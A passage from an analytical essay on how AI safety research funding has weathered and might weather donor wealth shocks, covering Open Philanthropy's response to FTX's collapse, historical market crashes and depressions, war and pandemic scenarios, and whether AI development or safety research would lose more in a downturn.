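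It also invited FTX's grantees in these three fields to apply for help, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for creditors. It promised to deal first with urgent cases that looked very strong, and to answer most others within six weeks. It judged them by the same standard as other applicants, but gave some weight to continuity.

Some grantees hoped the foundation would promise to cover any clawbacks, which it did not expect to do. A guarantee might have cost little if FTX's managers had left most grantees alone, but it could also have encouraged the managers to sue, since a rich foundation would be paying.

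With more applicants and less capital, Open Philanthropy then needed to raise its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it would still make a grant. It worked out the new bar in four steps.

1. It ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-related funders. The ranking combined rough estimates of impact with its grantmakers' intuitions. It could rank the first $1 million of a large grant above the second.
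2. It estimated how much it could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. It assumed that these causes would get 30% to 50% of all its money.
3. It divided the ranked grants into tiers and calculated what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
4. It decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and the fifth tier under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

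About 40% of the money it had granted in those 18 months would have qualified for the top four tiers, and about 70% for the top five. Its best guess was that 55% of its past grantmaking would have met the new bar. It still expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because FTX's collapse had left so many good projects without a funder.

These two statements are consistent only if money moved from some grantees to others. Suppose Open Philanthropy had been giving $100 million a year and kept its total the same. If $55 million went to projects like its old ones, $45 million was left for FTX's best grantees and for newcomers, but $45 million worth of projects that it would previously have supported got nothing. Raising the bar let it fund the best of FTX's projects in place of the weakest of its own, but didn't increase the amount of research that the field could afford.

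Open Philanthropy could have given more, but it chose to leave room for its spending to grow. It said that its longtermist spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital within 20 years. That implies it was spending about 2.5% of the capital a year if the capital earned nothing, or about 4% if it earned 5% a year. Some readers urged it to spend more for a year or so, arguing that good projects would otherwise close for good and that people would become afraid to start new ones. Others replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project was worth saving, and suggested three months' funding to help people move on.

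Open Philanthropy protected its longtermist grants better than some of its other giving. In April 2023 GiveWell's middle forecast was that it would get $251 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $102 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving across all causes from $650 million in 2022 to $700 million in 2023. So AI safety was among the causes it favoured when it had less to give, much as the Packard Foundation had favoured its children's hospital over its science programme at tribal colleges.

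### The shortage of small grants in 2023

People who needed $25,000 or $50,000 had a harder time. Their natural alternative to FTX's regrantors was the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median AI safety grant was about $25,000. But in September 2023 the fund expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month for the next six months, or $2.7 million in all. It granted $6.7 million that year, about two thirds of it for AI safety.

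This shortage had more than one cause. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022, but the two organisations were trying to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy now planned to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, instead of giving directly, so the fund had to find other donors to receive this money. The change had nothing to do with FTX, but it came in the same year as the extra demand.

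Several new programmes tried to help, and four of them, including Manifund's regrants and Lightspeed Grants, planned to give $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023 across various causes. Some of that money came from existing donors, above all Tallinn. Lightspeed Grants started with $5 million, about 3% of the roughly $150 million requested by its around 600 applications. Many of the proposals were probably weak, but AI safety grantmakers said in mid-2023 that they had started to run out of money before they ran out of promising applicants.

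Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers as well. In September 2023, only one person there worked mainly on grants for technical AI safety. The Future Fund had relied on more than 100 regrantors, who could no longer give money away even though they still knew which projects needed it. Open Philanthropy was hiring for 16 positions on its catastrophic risk teams, but it expected building up its technical team to take several months.

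### How long the money took to come back

No single set of figures covers AI safety funding from 2022 to 2025. The table combines the best ones available.

| Year | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $115 million | Main funders, including $32 million from FTX |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $88 million | McAleese's count, without government and company money |
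| 2025 | $566 million | Manifund's count, which defines the field more broadly |

The 2022 figure is the weakest. It assumes that McAleese correctly projected in July 2023 that the main funders would give about 30% less that year than in 2022. Two other observers thought this too pessimistic at the time because they expected around $60 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but McAleese's later count put it at $46 million. Large grants that cover several years also make single years hard to compare.

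If the table is roughly right, the other funders gave about $83 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $88 million in 2024, so they barely increased their giving. FTX had given $32 million in about six months, and at that pace it would have given about $128 million over 2023 and 2024. If total funding fell by 20% in 2023 instead of 30%, the other funders gave $68 million in 2022. Over the next two years they then gave about $32 million more than if they had stayed at that level, which would have replaced a quarter of the missing FTX money.

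The Survival and Flourishing Fund did respond, raising its giving from about $18 million across all causes in 2022 to around $30 million for AI safety alone in 2023. But the increase seems to have done little more than offset lower AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy.

Funding recovered in 2025. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving more than doubled its funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. If its grants on McAleese's narrower definition grew at the same rate, they reached about $133 million, more than the whole field received in 2022. The field therefore took between two and three years to return to its earlier level of funding.

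The field recovered mainly because its remaining donors became much richer and AI became more prominent. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023. If the market had stayed down, the field might have kept receiving $80 million to $90 million a year for much longer.

Even after this recovery, funding is below what people expected before the collapse. The Future Fund had talked of giving between $100 million and $1 billion in a year. About a fifth of its money went to AI safety in 2022, and the same share of $1 billion would have been about $200 million a year. Grantees had hired staff and signed leases expecting money on this scale, but the Future Fund's range was always too wide to be a reliable basis for a budget.

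### Which grantees found new money

Total funding does not show which organisations had to close or abandon projects. Those that coped best had several supporters and had spent little of the lost donor's money. ARC could return $1.25 million because others were ready to fund its work. Pew supported its election project with its own money. The Equal Justice Initiative saved its campaign despite losing a quarter of its budget, so a well-run organisation with a strong reputation can survive even a loss of that size.

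Lightcone had a strong reputation among funders too, but it had already spent its grants, was in the middle of expanding, and faced a lawsuit. It also lost Open Philanthropy's support, so only one of its three big funders remained, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, by late 2024 Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund it, and Open Philanthropy seemed to be avoiding projects that might harm Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz said publicly after the collapse that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him an excuse for it. The scandal may have made him more careful about what he funded, although Lightcone's appeal does not make that connection.

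Individual researchers with small grants were the least likely to have to repay anything, because suing them cost too much. But they were also the least able to go without new funding, and the funds that might have supported them were short of money for most of 2023. How many left the field is unknown. FTX's regrantors made decisions very quickly, so some of these researchers may have been doing work that a better-informed funder would not have chosen, and the field probably lost less useful research than the loss of money suggests.

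In the FTX case, the fourth premise holds for most of the money, at least for the first two years. It fails for the projects that other funders valued most, which could get help within weeks or months. The collapse of the largest funder would be more dangerous. In 2022, FTX provided about 28% of the field's money, and Open Philanthropy still had billions of dollars, a staff and a list of past grants to compare with FTX's. If Coefficient Giving failed today, the remaining funders would have to assess its grantees with far fewer people who knew them.

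Such a collapse is less likely than FTX's, because Good Ventures owns its endowment. The Future Fund disclosed no endowment, and some of its grants came straight from accounts of FTX companies, so its money disappeared with the business. If Moskovitz went bankrupt, his creditors would struggle to recover assets he gave to a foundation many years earlier. An endowment does not protect a foundation that keeps it all in one place, as Picower did. But a foundation with diversified investments can keep making grants after its founder loses his fortune. Donors who still hold their AI shares personally do not yet offer their grantees that protection.

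## How a depression caused by war or pandemic would differ from 2008 and 2022

Foundations that kept their grants level after 2008, and researchers who waited for new money after FTX failed, were lucky that share prices soon began to rise again. The fifth premise is that a catastrophe large enough to slow AI would reduce donors' wealth by more, and for longer, than 2008 or 2022 did. Historical evidence supports this for countries devastated by war, but it is weaker for the United States, home to the companies in which the main donors hold most of their known wealth.

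### Crashes and depressions since 1870

In 2006 the economist Robert Barro defined an economic disaster as a fall in GDP per person of at least 15% from peak to trough, however many years it took. He later lowered the threshold to 10% and, with José Ursúa, also counted falls in consumption (household spending). *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) found 152 such falls in GDP in 36 countries and 95 in consumption in 24. The average fall was 21% to 22% and lasted about three and a half years.

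Barro and Ursúa (2009), in *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, then compared these episodes with the stock market. They defined a depression as a fall of at least 10% in consumption or GDP, and a major depression as a fall of at least 25%. In wartime they relied mainly on consumption, because weapons production can raise GDP while households get poorer. They defined a stock-market crash as a loss of at least 25% after inflation, over one or more years. By these definitions, the United States had a crash but no depression in 2008, and no depression in 2022.

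"Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions" identifies 195 crashes and 84 depressions in 25 countries. In 58 cases, a crash and a depression came at the same time or in adjacent periods.

| | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a depression, given a crash | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of a major depression, given a crash | 3% | 43% |
| Chance of a crash, given a depression | 64% | 76% |
| Chance of a crash, given a major depression | 83% | 94% |

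The wartime odds are based on only 37 crashes, many of them in countries fighting the same world war, so they are less certain than they look. The peacetime odds held up better when Barro and Ursúa extended the sample to 30 countries. The chance of a depression after a peacetime crash was 22%, and the chance of a major one was still 3%. Those odds rose to 46% and 8% if the country also had a currency or banking crisis while much of the world was in trouble. Both were true in 2008, so American foundations were fairly lucky that no depression followed.

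Shares lost an average of 53% over 3.9 years when a crash and a depression came together, compared with 41% over 2.9 years in crashes without a depression. An investor in the first group therefore had about 20% less left at the bottom than one in the second. This difference is smaller than the fifth premise suggests, but the averages probably leave out the worst cases. For example, Barro and Ursúa had to exclude Malaysia and Singapore in the Second World War because there are no usable figures for them.

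Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimated that consumption falls by about 30% in the average disaster, reaches its lowest point after six years, and later regains only about half of the loss.

The United States did much better than most countries in both world wars. Its GDP rose strongly during the second, and its consumption held fairly steady. American shares lost 29% after inflation from 1939 to 1941, less than the 37% they lost in 2008. So even a very destructive war might leave American donors no worse off than an ordinary crash would, if the fighting stays far from the United States and its industries can keep working.

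### How long markets take to recover

The table compares the largest American crashes with the two most recent ones, with falls adjusted for inflation. Most of the figures come from Morningstar's *What We've Learned From 150 Years of Stock Market Crashes*, and the exact months for the older crashes come from Morningstar (2021).

| Peak | Fall | From peak to low | From low to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
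| June 1911 (First World War, influenza) | 51% | 9 years 6 months | 4 years |
| August 1929 | 79% | 2 years 9 months | 4 years 6 months |
| December 1972 (oil embargo, inflation) | 52% | 1 year 9 months | 8 years 9 months |
| August 2000 | 54% | 8 years 6 months | 4 years 3 months |
| 2007 (the second half of the same slump) | 52% | about 1 year 6 months | under 4 years 3 months |
| Early 2020 | 20% | about a month | 4 months |
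| December 2021 | 29% | 9 months | 1 year 6 months |

(Barro and Ursúa put the fall after 1929 at only 55%, because they used returns for whole calendar years and so missed the high and low points within a year.)

Share prices can stay below their old level for many years after they stop falling. After the crashes that began in 1911, 1929 and 2000, the market took between four and four and a half years to climb from its low back to its old level, and after the one that began in 1972 it took almost nine. A second shock can prolong a slump. Shares had almost regained their 2000 level in 2007 when the housing crisis pushed them down again, so a donor who had used up reserves in the first fall had little left for the second. A war followed by a pandemic or a banking crisis could do the same.

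The 2008 crisis was severe but short. In *The Great Depression and the Great Recession*, Bianchi (2015) used a statistical model to identify when financial markets behaved as they had in the early 1930s. The probability that they were in that state stayed near zero for decades, then jumped for a short period during the crisis.

Technology shares can take much longer to recover than the whole market. The Nasdaq Composite did not pass its March 2000 high until April 2015, according to AP's *Nasdaq sets record high, 15 years after dot-com bubble* (2015). Fox Business' *By the numbers* (2015) put the old high at 6,908 points in 2015 money, so the index was still 27% below it after inflation. This slow recovery is the most worrying precedent for AI safety donors. It followed a crash that involved no great war or pandemic, in which investors had paid too much for companies whose technology went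 on to succeed.

### Why the length of a slump matters more than its depth

Suppose a donor with assets *A* gives *G* a year and refuses to cut grants. Share prices fall by a fraction *f*, stay there for *T* years and then return to their old level. To pay a dollar of grants during the slump, the donor has to sell shares that would have been worth 1/(1 − *f*) dollars after the recovery. If the shares earn nothing else, the donor ends up with

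*A* − *GT* / (1 − *f*)

and runs out of money before the recovery if *T* is greater than *A*(1 − *f*)/*G*.

A donor with $100 million who gives $10 million a year would have $75 million left if prices fell by 60% for one year and then recovered, compared with $90 million without the crash. If prices instead fell by 40% and stayed low for eight years, the donor would run out of money after six. A donor who gave $5 million a year would still have $33 million when prices recovered after eight years, compared with $60 million without the crash.

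In a long slump, the usual protections would also run out one after another while donors' assets were still losing value. A foundation that sets its budget from a three-year average gets two years of partial relief, but in the cases Barro and Ursúa studied where a crash and a depression coincided, shares took almost four years to reach their lowest point. A three-year grant like Epoch AI's would run out at about the same time, and few nonprofits have enough savings to cover a year.

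Even after the 2008 crash, domestic grants from the 1,000 largest US foundations did not return to their pre-recession level until 2013, according to a study described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Under Pressure*.

### The pandemic of 2020

COVID-19 is the best counterexample to the fifth premise. It killed millions of people and closed much of the world economy, but American shares recovered within months and foundations gave more than ever. US foundation giving rose by 17% in 2020 to an estimated $88.55 billion, according to the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *Giving USA 2021* (2021). But US GDP fell by 2.3% that year, far too little to count as a depression.

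Markets rebounded in the second half of the year, when Americans do most of their giving. The school attributes the rebound mainly to the CARES Act, a huge package of economic relief passed by Congress, and to investors' hopes for a vaccine. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended the year 16.3% higher. Wealthier households were also better protected from the pandemic's economic effects than poorer ones.

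The pandemic did not leave foundations short of money, though giving to the arts fell by 7.5% and giving by companies, which depends more on profits, fell by 6.1%.

A worse catastrophe could remove the conditions that made this possible. Government money helped in 2020 because most workplaces were intact and could reopen. It cannot quickly replace a destroyed chip factory, and if there is less to buy, extra spending mainly raises prices. A central bank worried about inflation may then be unwilling to cut interest rates to support markets.

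That problem might arise even today. On 1 December 2026, oil prices rose by nearly 5% after reports of new attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). AI shares still rose that day, so investors evidently did not expect a catastrophe.

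Investors in 2020 could also imagine an end to the crisis. In a war with no obvious way out, or a pandemic for which nobody could make a vaccine, investors might be much less willing to buy shares. Banks and stock exchanges also stayed open in 2020, so people could keep trading. If exchanges closed, donors couldn't sell shares to pay for grants, even if the shares had kept their value.

### How much money donors move to relief

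A catastrophe may also give donors more urgent things to fund than AI safety. In the Great Recession this effect was tiny, and foundations' broader priorities hardly changed. By July 2009 the Foundation Center had found $322 million in grants and loans made in response to the crisis, and Candid estimates that foundations redirected close to 1% of their giving. The count included only publicly announced commitments, so the true share was probably higher.

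US foundations gave nearly $700 million after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and almost $500 million after the Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005. They typically used emergency funds, discretionary money or their endowments instead of cutting grants to their usual causes, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations not likely to make major shifts in causes they support*. A long depression would use up those reserves, so relief would be more likely to compete with ordinary grants.

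COVID-19 drew far more money. Early in the pandemic, Candid suggested that foundations might again redirect about 1%, or some $800 million. *Philanthropy and COVID-19* (2021), by Candid and the Center for Disaster Philanthropy, later counted $4.7 billion from independent foundations, out of $20.2 billion from all the donors it tracked. These totals include foreign donors, multi-year pledges and some double counting. In a survey of foundations, COVID-19 accounted for 12% of their giving in fiscal 2020 and 7% in 2021, according to The NonProfit Times' *Foundation Funding For COVID Dropped Mid-Pandemic*. Devex's *US foundations decrease global COVID-19 giving despite ongoing needs* notes that each foundation could decide what counted as COVID-19 giving, so some may have included grants they would have made anyway.

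Even shifting 12% of giving to COVID-19 did not have to reduce other grants, because total giving was growing. If foundations as a whole gave 17% more than in 2019 and spent 12% of the new total on COVID-19, they still had about 3% more for everything else. In a depression, the fall in giving and the shift to relief would both reduce other grants. If giving fell by a third and donors moved 12% of the remainder to relief, other causes would lose 41% of their funding, mostly because of the fall in wealth.

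National averages are a poor guide to what a few very rich donors will do, however. MacKenzie Scott alone gave about $4 billion for COVID-19 in 2020, almost as much as all the independent foundations in Candid's count. AI safety depends on donors who are similarly free to choose what they fund. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave to both the Future of Life Institute and COVID-19 relief. If a disaster struck after his fortune had shrunk, he might feel he could afford only one such gift. But a donor who believes that AI could kill everyone may think it wrong to stop funding safety research because of a smaller disaster.

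### A pandemic worse than COVID-19

The best evidence on the economic effects of a deadlier pandemic comes from the influenza of 1918–20. Barro and Ursúa think it probably caused the American depression of 1917–21, in which the economy shrank by 16%. Shares lost 47% from 1916 to 1920. Barro and Ursúa suspect that the influenza also caused several similar depressions abroad.

The influenza's economic effects are hard to separate from those of the war and its aftermath. Morningstar attributes the same slump to the First World War, the influenza and the bursting of a postwar bubble in car companies, and the US economy reached its low point in 1921, after the epidemic had ended. The 16% may overstate the effect of the disease. A future pandemic could still have a larger effect, because it could be far deadlier than influenza, especially if someone designed the virus to be.

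If American shares lost 47% again, donors would be about as badly off as the hypothetical donor in the section on wealth, whose portfolio lost 42% in a repeat of 2022, but they would probably wait longer for prices to recover. A pandemic would not damage buildings, chip factories and power stations as a war could. Banks and exchanges can now operate with many of their staff at home, but not if too many of the people who maintain electricity and communications are sick, dead or afraid to go to work.

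Donors' priorities would probably change most in a depression caused by war or pandemic. Coefficient Giving also funds pandemic prevention, so it already has the staff and contacts to move money from AI to biosecurity, and it might well do so during a severe pandemic. Some AI safety researchers might also move to biosecurity, and extra grants would not bring them back.

### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI systems run on. In the most extreme of five scenarios by Bloomberg Economics (2026), China invades, the United States intervenes and the world loses access to Taiwan's chips. The factories might survive a Chinese blockade, but nothing could leave the island.

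The economists estimated the effects of chip shortages, lost trade and a financial market shock. They assumed that factories cannot substitute anything else for chips, so production falls in proportion to the chip supply. In the war scenario, advanced electronics production outside China falls by 75%.

| | GDP in the first year, war | GDP in the first year, blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
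| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |

The war would also cost Japan 14.7% of its GDP, South Korea 23% and the European Union 10.9%. These losses would count as depressions on Barro's scale, but the American loss would not. The US economy would shrink more than it did after 2008, but far less than in the 1930s.

The donors' shares would probably do much worse than the American economy. Bloomberg Economics modelled the financial shock of the war as a jump in market uncertainty similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but warned that the real shock could be larger because share prices and companies' investment depend heavily on optimism about AI. The ten largest customers of TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, are together worth $14 trillion. The biggest American technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, so a donor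 who diversified into an ordinary index fund would also be exposed.

New York's banks and exchanges would probably stay open, since this scenario assumes that neither side strikes the other's homeland. Donors with listed shares could sell them, but at very low prices. The OpenAI Foundation might find no buyer for its stake, and Anthropic's employees might be unable to sell many of their shares if the war began before spring 2027.

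How long this lasted would depend on what happened to the factories. The economists modelled a war of one year for simplicity, but thought a few months plausible. If the factories survived a blockade but had been idle, restarting exports could take months, and share prices might recover almost as fast as they did after 2022. If the fighting destroyed the factories, their owners would need years to replace them, and the crash in technology shares might look more like the one that began in 2000. (The shortage would also limit AI companies, which could partly offset the harm to safety.)

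Donors would have less reason to abandon AI safety in a war between the two leading AI powers than in a pandemic. They would want to help refugees and prevent escalation, but the war would also make military AI more dangerous, and some donors might see work on AI policy as part of the response.

Bloomberg Economics considers both the war and the full blockade unlikely. It thinks the most likely scenario is a further rise in tension, which would cost the world only 0.2% of GDP.

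### A nuclear exchange

Bloomberg Economics assumed that nobody would use nuclear weapons. Economists have no past nuclear exchange to study, so the nearest evidence comes from the countries that the Second World War devastated. German GDP per person fell by 74% to its low in 1946. In Japan, GDP fell by 50% and consumption by 64%. Nuclear attacks destroyed two Japanese cities, but most of the country's losses came from the rest of the war.

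Adjusted for inflation, German shares lost 85% of their value between 1939 and 1948. The authorities controlled share prices from 1943 until 1948, so owners could not tell what their shares were worth. Barro and Ursúa also found gaps in the records for France in 1940–41, for Belgium and the Netherlands in 1944–46 and for Spain in 1936–40. Some gaps like these occurred because the stock market had closed.

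A foundation in such a country could not have followed a rule to spend 5% of its assets, because it would not have known what they were worth and might not have been able to sell them. An American foundation would face the same problem if a nuclear attack shut the exchanges and banks. Even a foundation with plenty of government bonds could not pay its grantees unless someone could process the payments. Cash kept at banks in several countries might help a nonprofit for a few months.

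These collapses took years, whereas a nuclear exchange could destroy dozens of cities in a day. It would probably kill many AI safety researchers, since many live around San Francisco, London or Washington.

Unlike a market crash, a war or pandemic could remove researchers as well as funding, and money and people cannot replace each other. If a war killed or displaced half the researchers, at most half the work could continue, even if every grant arrived on time. A 40% cut in grants on top of that might not reduce research any further, because the remaining money would still be enough to pay the remaining researchers. Technical researchers would also need electricity and working computers, and policy researchers would need a government that could still act on their advice.

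Losing donors would do the most damage to AI safety research in a catastrophe that kept share prices low for five or ten years but left researchers, banks and power supplies mostly intact. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories without spreading to the United States could do this, and so could a long pandemic without a vaccine. In a nuclear war that reached American cities, the donors' losses would be one of the smaller obstacles to safety research.

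## Whether AI development would lose less than safety research

In a long depression AI companies would lose money too. The sixth premise holds that they would lose proportionally less than safety researchers.

### Comparing the two losses

Safety researchers get *S* × *K*/*C* done before AI becomes dangerous, where *K* is the AI development left before that point, and *S* and *C* are the amounts of safety research and AI development done each year.

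If dangerous AI is ten years away at today's pace, a depression that halves the speed of both AI development and safety research would make it twenty years away. Safety researchers would still complete ten years' worth of work before it arrives. If the depression instead cut development by 50% and safety research by 70%, researchers would work at 30% of their current speed for twenty years and complete only six years' worth of work, a loss of 40%.

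Both examples assume that the depression lasts until AI becomes dangerous. If it ends sooner, after *T* years, and both rates return to normal, the total amount of safety work changes by

(*c* − *s*) × *T*

years' worth at the normal pace, where *s* and *c* are the fractions by which safety research and development fell. A three-year depression with cuts of 70% and 50% would therefore cost 0.6 years' worth of safety work. That is 6% of the total if dangerous AI was ten years away, but 20% if it was three years away.

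### Where the comparison breaks down

The formula is about work, so applying it to the available figures, which are for money, assumes that the same percentage cut in funding slows safety research and AI development equally. If safety progress is instead proportional to money to the power 0.8, and AI progress to money to the power 0.5, halving both budgets leaves safety research at 57% of its old speed and AI development at 71%. Safety research then loses 19% relative to AI development. If the exponents are swapped, it gains 23%.

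Those exponents are illustrations, and it is hard to say which should be larger. Safety organisations spend much of their money on salaries, so they have to cut staff soon after they lose grants. But a funder can drop the weakest projects first, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed, so the first cuts may do little harm.

If AI companies stopped buying chips tomorrow, they could still train models for years on the computers they already have. Google told investors that its servers generally have useful lives of six years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an industry blog's summary of the big technology companies' results. But development would slow much sooner if progress depends on increasing computing power every year.

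The formula also leaves out how some safety research depends on AI development. Researchers need advanced models to study behaviour that weaker ones do not show. In a slump they would have to wait longer for those models, which makes the extra years less valuable.

Finally, *C* is the pace of whoever is going to get there first. If a depression halved the pace of American development but didn't slow China's, *C* would fall only to the Chinese pace. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*When it all comes crashing down*) that China is less exposed to an AI crash because its policy centres on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. But Bloomberg Economics expects a war over Taiwan to shrink China's economy by more than America's.

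### How companies pay for AI development

AI companies get money from customers, investors, lenders and, to a much smaller extent, governments. Together, these sources provide far more than donors give to safety research.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Donor funding for AI safety expected in 2026 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | 10.9 |
| Anthropic's share listing, November 2026 | 81 |
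| AI-related debt issued by October 2026 | over 680 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 720–740 |

(The last two rows overlap, because companies borrow some of the money they spend. Much of the capital spending also pays for serving customers, not for developing new models.)

OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and spent more than twice that. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The two companies count some sales differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look higher by comparison, but this can't explain such a large difference in losses.

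OpenAI therefore depends on new capital. In November it was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had put off any share listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Anthropic has much larger reserves. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing. The listing raised that to about $203 billion. But Anthropic has also signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, and it cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. Its reserves would cover less than half of this amount, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

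The big technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, but they are now close to the limit of what they can afford that way. In mid-2025 Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending 60% of their operating cash flow on capital projects, a record at the time, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their entire operating cash flow on such projects. Over the previous twelve months, the three companies and Microsoft had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

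Companies had issued over $680 billion of debt for AI computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese report on the US Federal Reserve's latest review of financial stability. The $680 billion was about 31% of borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a somewhat lower estimate from another source.

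Seven companies have also made about $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt, such as leases, contracts and guarantees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that their customers have bought with borrowed money, and some own shares in those customers. If one large company failed to pay, several others could therefore be in financial trouble within weeks.

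### What a depression would cut first

AI developers would probably lose access to new capital first. Investors who have just lost half their money are reluctant to buy new shares, and lenders charge higher interest or stop lending to risky borrowers. OpenAI would be affected soonest. If its revenue halved and its costs stayed the same, its loss would rise to about $16 billion a quarter, and it would be trying to raise that money in the worst market for decades. On the same assumptions, Anthropic would lose about $9 billion a quarter. Its reserves could cover that for more than five years, though its computing costs are due to rise.

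Investors are still eager to fund AI, as Anthropic's listing in a weak market showed. SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, had raised $75 billion in its listing in June, according to CBS News. But a depression would be much worse than a weak market, and investors might not stay as eager in one.

The four big technology companies would cut construction next. Reducing capital spending by a third would free roughly $240 billion a year, more than enough to repair their finances. How quickly they could do this depends on their contracts. Google alone has promised to buy $924 billion of goods and services and has another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that have not started yet. Together these equal more than five years of its current capital spending.

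A company short of money also has to choose between serving its customers and training new models. Customers bring in revenue immediately, while a new model may take a year or more to pay for itself. One reader of *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* pointed out that companies can cut training and research at short notice, but data centres built to serve customers need years of use to pay for themselves. On this view, a depression could slow AI development much more than it reduced AI companies' revenue.

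But the same reader expected a glut to make computing cheap. If the price halved, a company could halve its research budget and still run as many experiments. Companies locked into fixed contracts would not get the lower price, but if their customers bought less, they could use the idle computers they were already paying for to do training. That might be better for them than a lower price.

Computing would not stay cheap indefinitely. AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, as they wear out and better ones replace them, and companies would be ordering few new ones. If the depression began with the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, computing would be scarce from the start.

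The last crash is a discouraging precedent for safety researchers. In 2023, when grants for AI safety fell by perhaps 30%, companies could still borrow $130 billion for AI computing. But that crash was mild and came just as ChatGPT made AI famous.

### Whether governments would step in

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that AI companies would respond to a bust by seeking defence and national security contracts, because these are a reliable source of government money. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025 to expand military uses of AI. Chatham House assumed that language models were reaching a plateau, which they were not, but the argument applies to a depression with any cause. It is strongest for one caused by a war, because governments would want the technology most then.

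Military contracts could keep a company's researchers employed, but they could not replace private investment on its present scale. Another reader of "We're not prepared for an AI market crash" noted that $600 billion a year was more than half the US military budget, and the four big technology companies now plan to spend more than that. But a government would not need to match them. Adjusted for inflation, the whole Manhattan Project cost no more than these companies now spend in three weeks. A government that paid only for research, and took over idle data centres for it, could make substantial progress with a small fraction of the present money.

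Not all military work would bring dangerous AI closer. Chatham House expects a shift from chatbots and image generators to autonomous weapons and intelligence analysis. Fitting an existing model into a drone creates new dangers but adds little to AI's general abilities.

Governments could also support AI companies indirectly by rescuing the financial system. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he expects the Federal Reserve to pump in huge amounts of cash if the AI bubble bursts, as it did after 2008. It would have a strong reason to, since the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion in exposure to technology companies, data centres and related businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International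 Monetary Fund, was less confident in late 2025. She thought a weak dollar, political pressure on the Federal Reserve and record government debt would limit what the United States could do.

A cash rescue that lifted share prices would help Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic's shareholders as well as AI companies, so grants and development would recover together. A rescue through military contracts would be the worst outcome for the ratio of safety research to development, because it would help only the companies, raising *C* but not *S*.

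### Why donors might hold out longer

The case against the sixth premise starts with how much more money AI development needs than safety research. AI companies need hundreds of billions of dollars in new money every year, from many investors and lenders who believe it will pay off. Safety research needs about $2 billion a year, and a handful of people could supply all of it without expecting a return.

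Anthropic's founders would still have enough money to fund AI safety research after a severe fall in share prices. If the company's shares lost 90% of their listing price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $11 billion, six times what Manifund expects all donors to give to AI safety in 2026.

AI development also depends on growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four big technology companies will probably spend a trillion dollars on capital projects in 2027. If lenders became nervous and the companies merely repeated their 2026 spending, they would be 27% below that. (Safety research has been growing even faster. If its funding tripled again in 2027, as it did in 2026, keeping it level would put it 67% below trend.)

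The difference in size means donors could easily keep *s* smaller than *c* and avoid a large cut in safety research, but they might not. The Packard Foundation could have kept its grants level for years and chose not to. Investors stop paying because they have lost confidence or money, whereas donors may stop because they want to save what they have left.

### Safety teams in companies and governments

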